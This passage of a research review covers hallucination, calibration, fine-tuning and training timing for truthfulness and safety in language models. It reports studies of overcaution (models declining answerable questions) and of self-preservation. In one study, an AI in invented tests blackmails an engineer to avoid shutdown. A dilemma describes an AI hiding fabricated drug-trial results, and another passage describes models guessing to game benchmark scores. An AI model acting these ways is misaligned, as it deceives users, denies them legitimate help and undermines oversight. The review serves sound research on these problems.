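Deployed models still guess partly because of how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. On the SimpleQA test, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. It answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it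 often declined. The bound still allows developers to train a model to decline when it is unsure.

### Varying the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how many facts appeared only once in the training data. They first used bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence by looking only at the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of these singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated facts that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose as well.

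In one experiment, small versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, were fine-tuned on biographies of invented people. The share of singletons, facts that appeared only once in the training data, ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained with fewer singletons made fewer false statements, recalled facts better and had a shorter plateau before they started learning. But the total number of examples was fixed, so fewer singletons also meant more exposures for the people who remained, and this repetition alone could explain much of the benefit.

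Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce hallucination by making models less calibrated. During the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, the rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while it kept improving slowly in a model trained without the repetition.

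The best time for repetition differed between T5 and GPT-2. In T5, repetition at the end of training reduced hallucination, while repetition at the start had no lasting effect on it. In GPT-2, repetition at the end increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repetition at both the start and the end helped neither model. Most current language models are closer to GPT-2 in design, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how repetition would affect them.

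The reduction in hallucination is also less impressive because of how Miao and Kearns measured it. The models wrote biographies without a prompt, so a model could make fewer false statements by writing about the repeated people more often. They give a similar explanation, that repetition moves probability towards facts the model has learned well. That shift wouldn't help a user who asks about Verhoeven, unless her biography was one of those repeated.

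### Probability on unseen statements

If calibration forces a model to make false statements, giving up calibration might seem enough to stop them. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that it isn't. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that don't appear in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, with at most K true statements and U unseen ones,

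hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K ÷ (εU))

with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If K is one ten-thousandth of U and ε is 0.01, the factor in brackets is 0.99. There is then a 99% chance that at least 99% of the probability on unseen statements goes to false ones. A miscalibrated model hallucinates just as much if it gives unseen statements the same total probability.

Das and Srivastava's bound also doesn't weaken as the training text grows, whereas one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds does unless they add an assumption. In this framework, a model can avoid all false statements only if it never goes beyond its training data. But this conclusion assumes that nothing in the data indicates which unseen statements are true.

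In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption for some statements. They suppose that the training data make certain unseen statements plausible, and that each of these has a probability between α and β of being true. A model should then produce between α ÷ (1 − α) and β ÷ (1 − β) true statements from this group for every false one. If α and β are both one half, it would produce one true statement (a discovery) for every false one (a hallucination).

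Models trained to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences made more correct discoveries when their training data contained more singletons. Removing singletons to reduce hallucination could therefore also make a model worse at guessing, at least in fields where existing knowledge narrows the possibilities.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

False answers can also increase when developers fine-tune a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They prompted the model with ten different sets of solved examples, collected 170 answers to each question, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right.

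The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data, so it had to answer with knowledge from pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After five to ten epochs, when accuracy on new questions was highest, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs, it had learned everything, and the unknown examples had done clear harm. A straight-line formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

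test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is in percent, and K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the dataset. If half of the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about four points. In one such run, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on facts it did not know, it became less accurate even on facts it had known very well. Its accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Learning unknown facts of one kind, such as where a place is, also led to errors on other kinds, such as who founded a company, but each example lowered accuracy on those other kinds by less than half as much.

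One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. The experiments behind this proposal used only one model and didn't test it against other explanations.

### Habits, capacity and similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open model, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew rose to 93% in the first epochs, as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

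Researchers considered three explanations for why teaching a model new facts leads to false answers. The model might have learned to answer whether or not it knows, in which case the harm should be similar whatever the new facts are about. It might have run out of capacity, in which case the harm should depend mainly on how many facts it learned. Or the new facts might have interfered with stored facts about similar things.

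Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in every case. After a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by at most four points at any scale.

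The researchers also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities. These are the results for 10,000 new facts:

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
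|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence that similarity matters, and it agrees with the analysis in *Memorization Sinks*. The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Recording which of about 200 countries each of a million places is in takes only about 8 million bits, not counting the places' names, while a model of this size could store about 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. The new facts may have been too few to fill the model's capacity.

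A habit of guessing could also depend on the form of the question. A model that learns to guess about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" might not start guessing about names that look like cities. Kaplan and colleagues have further evidence for interference, because the model's representations of real places changed by about 11% when it learned realistic names and about 5% when it learned random identifiers. But they counted only errors on facts that the model had known before, and habit may matter more for facts it never knew. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier work found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much as they learned to respond to the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data.

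### How one fact can disturb another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple mathematical model of memory. Every subject has a key, which is a list of numbers that represents it, and the memory connects each key to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of a possible answer for Milan by

change = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two keys

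The more similar the keys, the more the new fact pushes Milan towards Greece. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once another country's score overtakes Italy's. For a given fact, the risk grows with the learning rate and with the accumulated overlap,

S = number of new facts × average squared overlap

and falls with the lead that the right answer had before fine-tuning.

This explains the order of the rows in the table, but not all the results if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. For a million random identifiers, S would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 realistic names, it could not exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but the drop was at most four points with the identifiers and ten with the realistic names. The measured similarities probably include a component that all the model's representations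 share and that doesn't cause interference. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first is for developers who want a model to learn a task but no new facts. They update only the attention layers and leave the feed-forward layers, which seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge, unchanged. The second, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. It trains the model on known facts for one epoch, saves a copy, and then adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model's predictions move away from the copy's:

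| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary training | 91% |

Self-distillation resembles the penalty that Marek and colleagues used to protect a model's English, but it compares predictions on the fine-tuning data, so it needs no older text. Methods that limit how far the weights can move worked much less well, leaving accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%. They restrict harmless weight changes as much as harmful ones, whereas a penalty on predictions directly limits changes to the model's answers.

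Both remedies also worked when models were fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset that teaches models to follow instructions and contains facts only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. On a test of instruction following, self-distillation scored 52.3%, ordinary fine-tuning 50.5% and attention-only training 47.2%.

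## When to teach facts and when to train for truthfulness

Fine-tuning can add facts to a finished model, but it can also damage the model's recall of facts it had already learned. Developers who want truthful answers therefore have to choose when to teach facts and when to train the model in how to use them. There is better evidence on when to teach facts than on when to train for truthfulness, because most experiments that varied the timing of behavioural training measured safety or values instead.

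### Three aims

A developer faces three separate problems with a fact like Ada Verhoeven's birthplace. The model has to store the fact. If the web also contains a popular wrong answer, the model has to give the right one instead. If it has stored neither, it should answer "I don't know."

More exposures help a model retain a claim, even if the claim is false. Suppose forty family-history sites have copied a mistake and list Verhoeven's birthplace as Zwolle, while one archive lists Deventer. Next-token prediction will probably make "Zwolle" the likelier answer. To answer "Deventer", the model must have learned something more general, such as that archives are more reliable than copied family trees. That lesson applies to many subjects and stays valid as the model learns new facts, so a developer could teach it at almost any stage, provided later training doesn't erase it.

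Declining is different because the right response depends on what the model knows at the time. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions, finds that it can answer 600, and trains it to decline the other 400. Mid-training then teaches it the answers to 100 of those 400 and makes it forget 60 of the 600. If the model has only memorized which questions to decline, it will now refuse 100 questions it could answer and guess at 60 it can't.

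A rule based on confidence would last longer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and declining earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right expects to earn

p − c(1 − p)

by answering. This is positive when p > c ÷ (1 + c), so with a penalty of three points the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The same rule works after the model learns new facts, as long as its confidence still matches its accuracy. If further training raises its confidence but not its accuracy, it will start answering questions it ought to decline. Developers therefore need to check abstention, and perhaps train it again, after any stage that changes either the model's knowledge or its confidence.

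### Facts during and after pretraining

A developer can spread exposures to a fact throughout pretraining, concentrate them in mid-training, or add them later through continued pretraining.

In the Hubble experiments, copies concentrated in the last quarter of a run left stronger memories than the same number spread over the whole run. Late copies work best while the learning rate is still well above zero. But in Gao and colleagues' small network, late repetition of some associations badly hurt recall of the rest. A reasonable compromise is to include a fact in varied wording throughout pretraining and repeat it in mid-training if it is important.

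Continued pretraining starts at a disadvantage because the learning rate has usually fallen close to zero, so developers have to raise it again. The new text also doesn't refresh old facts unless developers mix in some of the earlier training data (replay).

In January 2026, *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* tracked this process epoch by epoch. The researchers chose 100 people and places, collected 9,171 Wikipedia articles that mentioned them, and replaced each with its latest version. They trained three instruction-tuned models on the new versions for ten epochs. After every epoch, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place and scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. With the best method, OLMo 7B's average score rose from about 41% to 49% in two epochs and then declined.

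In the paper's 100-epoch run, continued repetition made the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, worse at answering the questions. It was trained on only the main article about each person or place. Its score peaked at 37% to 38% within five epochs, then fell to between 20% and 23%, below the original model's score of about 30%, while its loss stayed low. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have chosen one of the worst for factual questions.

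Forgetting may explain only part of the collapse. Accuracy on general multiple-choice tests fell from 50% to below 30%, which is close to guessing, within ten epochs. The researchers had trained a chat model on plain articles, so it may have partly lost the ability to answer questions. They also trained only a small set of weights added to the attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned only about 1% of new facts when they updated its attention layers alone, so this set-up was probably a poor way to store facts. The result is a strong reason not to judge continued pretraining by its loss, but weaker evidence that continued pretraining can't work.

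According to the researchers, a subject's frequency in the original pretraining data was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned and kept the updated facts. They counted a subject as learned when its score reached 60%. Even the less frequent subjects appeared in at least 1,000 documents, far more than a typical long-tail fact does.

Part of the effect of frequency comes from the 60% mark, because frequent subjects started much closer to it. The gains were almost the same for both groups. At the best checkpoint of each of the three models, the average score had risen by 7, 3 and 12 percentage points for frequent subjects and by 9, 3 and 11 for less frequent ones. Prior exposure clearly affected which subjects a model knew well, but its effect on how much new information the model absorbed is less certain.

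Giving a model the relevant article along with the question worked better than any of the training. Llama 3.2 1B scored about 60% with the article, compared with about 42% at its best checkpoint without it. For facts that change often, supplying documents may work better than repeatedly retraining the model.

The format of the training text matters as well as its timing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) taught Anthropic's models about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. They presented the same information either as ordinary documents or as chats between a user and the assistant. Models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. The researchers suggest that chat training can also teach a model that the assistant invents answers on this topic. If they are right, developers should teach facts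 through documents first and train the model to answer questions afterwards.

### Safety training with different starting points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Their interventions were harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and, in some runs, a special tag inserted into harmful text. The interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, and the models trained only on safe text until then. One model never received the interventions.

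The researchers then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, using two methods to generate responses. Ordinary top-k sampling picks each token from the ten most probable. SafeBeam develops ten candidate responses in parallel and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the special tag.

| Test | Safest start with top-k sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
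|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After extra training on school mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Under attack with optimized text added to requests | little difference | 20% or 60% |

An early start probably helps SafeBeam because the model has longer to learn what the tag means. Sam and colleagues suggest that with ordinary sampling, a model may benefit from learning language and general knowledge first, but they did not test this explanation.

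These results compare longer and shorter periods of safety training more than early and late ones, because the interventions continued to the end of the run once they began. A model that started them earlier also saw more of them. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, which suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation. But they did not train a model that received the interventions only early in the run. Later papers cite this work as evidence that starting earlier is better. That claim fits most of the SafeBeam results but not the results with ordinary sampling.

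None of these tests measured truthfulness. The paper does report accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The model with interventions from the start scored 12.7%, the models with later starts scored 10.0% and 5.8%, and the model without interventions scored 6.0%. The rewritten pages may have contained facts that were missing from the safe text, in which case the difference comes from content rather than timing.

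### Early exposure before post-training

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, came closer to a comparison at equal exposure. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained it on text about music, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry, which made it forget some of what it had learned about music. Each version of the model saw the same music text exactly once, but the share it saw during pretraining varied from none to all.

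Right after post-training, the models that had seen all the music text in that stage predicted new music text best. After the chemistry training, the order reversed, and models that had seen more of the music text during pretraining did better. A developer who cares about performance at both points would split the text between the two stages.

In another experiment, post-training on music continued until each model stopped improving. The models then did about equally well on music, whether or not they had seen it in pretraining. But those that had seen it forgot less during the later chemistry training, so a test given straight after post-training would have missed the benefit.

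Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear network in which some features are useful only for music. Without any music in pretraining, the network never forms these features, and gradient descent can't create them later because their strength is exactly zero. Post-training must instead change features that other subjects also use, and the chemistry training overwrites those changes. Even a little music in pretraining can be enough to form the music-only features. The argument is less certain for a real language model, whose features rarely start at exactly zero.

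Differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with the evidence that facts last better when a model sees them late. Feng and colleagues measured how well models predict new text about music, which any music document can help with, and did not test facts from particular documents. Their models also forgot because the subject changed abruptly after training, while in the Hubble experiments the same kind of general text continued until the end. Late exposure may be best if the developer releases the model unchanged, and early exposure may be safer if further training will follow.

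### Persona data from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant judged the preceding text in the first person according to a constitution written for the experiment. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on the comments throughout a run of 500 billion tokens, while another trained on them only during mid-training. Both trained on the same set of tokens, and all models received the same post-training.

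The model that saw the comments throughout followed the constitution better and made fewer harmful choices in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. In the dilemmas, it beat the mid-training version by 19 percentage points, while the gap had been only about four points with a smaller model and a shorter run. Mid-training alone was at least as good at making the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

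The paper reports that models with comments from the start ranked "truthfulness" and "justice" highest among 16 values, but the ranking doesn't measure factual accuracy. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Reporting them counts towards truthfulness, and hiding them so that patients keep the drug counts towards care. A model that always makes the honest choice can still be wrong about facts such as Verhoeven's birthplace.

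The first model saw comments from start to finish and the second only at the end, so the first started earlier but also had more varied contexts and longer spacing between comments. The main comparison therefore again doesn't isolate the effect of starting early. Most of the advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training responses expressed the same character as the comments. Minder and colleagues then removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had seen comments throughout still cited that article about a fifth as often as before, while a model trained without comments never cited it.

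After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models complied with 20% to 60% of harmful requests on one test, up from about 2%. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. The model trained with comments from the start kept its lead on the constitution and the dilemmas, but its early training did not clearly protect it from becoming less safe.

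### Teaching reasons

The effects of training may also last longer and apply more widely if it teaches reasons along with behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations only reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%.

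The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant helps them think it through. Training on three million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a less encouraging result in March 2026. Between pretraining and reasoning training, the researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well. They trained a second version on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar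 situations. On most tests of ordinary chat, the first two versions behaved about equally well, and on tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

Both findings could be right. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning aimed at avoiding harm, which may have reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI used mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks instead and deliberately left out safety training. Unlike Kutasov's documents, OpenAI's did not teach a model about its own constitution. OpenAI's researchers tested inserting the documents at only one point in training and suggest that an earlier point might work better.

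Success in one company's tests also doesn't show that this kind of training works everywhere. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed it only in a narrow range of situations. This is one of several reasons Lindsey gives for changing the research priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, not a finding about timing. Still, it suggests that a model trained to admit ignorance about birthplaces may go on inventing legal cases. Explaining why a guess could mislead someone might help the model apply the lesson more widely, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test that.

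### Calibration and abstention in post-training

Studies that follow a model through post-training give more direct evidence on truthfulness. They compare successive stages, which differ in both content and timing, so they can show at which stage a problem appears but not whether the same training would have worked better at another time.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the loss of calibration that OpenAI found in GPT-4 as a general effect of post-training that occurs even when accuracy improves. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) measured part of this change in four open training recipes. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, overconfidence rose by an average of 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy hardly changed.

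Rescaling the probabilities to make them less extreme repaired most of this damage, leaving calibration about as good as before preference training. The model's confidence was also about as useful as before for telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that preference training had mainly exaggerated the model's confidence, and that correcting it afterwards could be enough.

Good calibration still doesn't guarantee that a model will decline when it should, because the model may barely act on useful information about its own uncertainty. In the same paper, models were told how sure they needed to be before answering. In eight models, raising this threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share of questions they declined by between −0.6 and +4.8 percentage points.

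Supervised fine-tuning can make a model decline too few questions or too many. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and found that it became much worse during this stage at declining questions that lacked necessary details. The paper suggests that the training data may have contained too few such questions. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made abstention worse too. But *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes models that decline because the prompt offers that option, even when they could answer, and traces this behavior mainly to supervised fine-tuning.

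Reinforcement learning can also improve abstention if the rewards are right. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), it made a model much better at declining unanswerable questions and explaining what was wrong with them. The model's accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly, but it also refused them needlessly slightly more often than with supervised fine-tuning alone.

Unanswerable questions are easier to use at any stage of training because their labels stay correct as the model learns. "How old was she when she moved?" has no answer without knowing who "she" is. But the correct answer to "Where was Ada Verhoeven born?" changes from "I don't know" to "Deventer" if the model learns the fact between one checkpoint and the next. Success on questions with missing details is therefore only partial evidence that a model will recognize gaps in its own knowledge.

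### Early, late or repeated training

Pretraining covers far more subjects and kinds of text than post-training, so a model trained for truthfulness early could learn to distinguish reliable from unreliable statements in many contexts. The experiments with music and persona data also suggest that early lessons can survive later training better. The case for early training is most convincing for teaching a model to prefer truth to common falsehoods, but weak for teaching it to decline questions it can't answer. A model early in pretraining knows almost nothing, so if developers train it to admit every gap, it may learn to decline nearly everything.

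Late training lets developers test which questions a nearly finished model can answer and train it accordingly. They can also correct the overconfidence that preference training adds, which they couldn't do in advance. But the effects of late training may be shallow. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, comments introduced only in mid-training helped the model resist harmful requests but did little to improve its choices in unfamiliar dilemmas.

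Truthfulness training may need repeating because each round of continued pretraining can teach a model new facts, remove others and weaken behaviours it learned earlier. The 3,000 replayed safety examples show that a small amount of data can restore a behaviour. But replaying old abstention examples unchanged could do harm. An example that taught the model to decline the question about Verhoeven's birthplace becomes wrong once mid-training has taught it the answer. Developers would have to test the model again and update the labels before each repetition.

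On present evidence, the best plan is probably to teach general lessons about reliable sources during pretraining, train abstention once the model has learned most of its facts, and repeat that training after every substantial update. The last two steps make sense mainly because the questions a model should decline to answer change as its knowledge changes. The first step is more of a guess, since its support comes from experiments on safety, values and skills.

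### An experiment at equal exposure counts

Researchers could test the three approaches with a billion-parameter model and invented facts, so that they know exactly what is in the training data. The main run would present 2,000 facts 100 times each in varied wording, half of them early in training and half late. A round of continued pretraining would then add 1,000 more. Another 1,000 facts would appear in two versions, with the false one ten times as common as the true one but always in less reliable sources. A final 1,000 would never appear, to test whether the model answers "I don't know" when asked about them.

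Every version of the model would also see the same number of truthfulness examples, say 40,000, once each. Some of these would favour a well-sourced statement over a more popular false one, and others would show an assistant declining to guess. Only their timing would differ:

- all in the first quarter of pretraining
- all in the last quarter
- evenly spread over pretraining
- in four equal blocks, three during pretraining and the last after the new facts.

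A control model would receive 40,000 ordinary questions and answers instead, because practice with the question format can itself raise scores. One set of runs would keep the learning rate constant and another would follow a normal schedule, to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of timing. The test questions would cover facts that are not in the truthfulness examples.

The "I don't know" examples would need two sets of labels, one based on what the model knows when it sees each example and the other on what a trial run showed it would know at the end of training. If early training failed with the first set but worked with the second, the problem would be outdated labels rather than training early.

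The researchers would test each model after pretraining, after training on the new facts, and after fine-tuning on an unrelated subject. They would measure separately how well it recalls facts, how often it chooses the true version over the popular one, and how often it declines questions it can and can't answer. A single accuracy score wouldn't distinguish a model that has forgotten a fact from one that can recall it but now declines to state it. The researchers would run each schedule at least three times to estimate how much of any difference is due to chance.

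If early examples last better, the models that saw them in the first quarter of pretraining should lose the least ground during the final fine-tuning, even if they start it behind. If recency matters most, the models that saw them in the last quarter should lead at the end of pretraining and then lose ground. Repeated training should do best on the newly added facts, but only if its labels are current. If evenly spread examples did just as well on those facts, the model would have learned a rule about its own confidence that still holds after it gains new knowledge, and developers could stop retraining it after every update.
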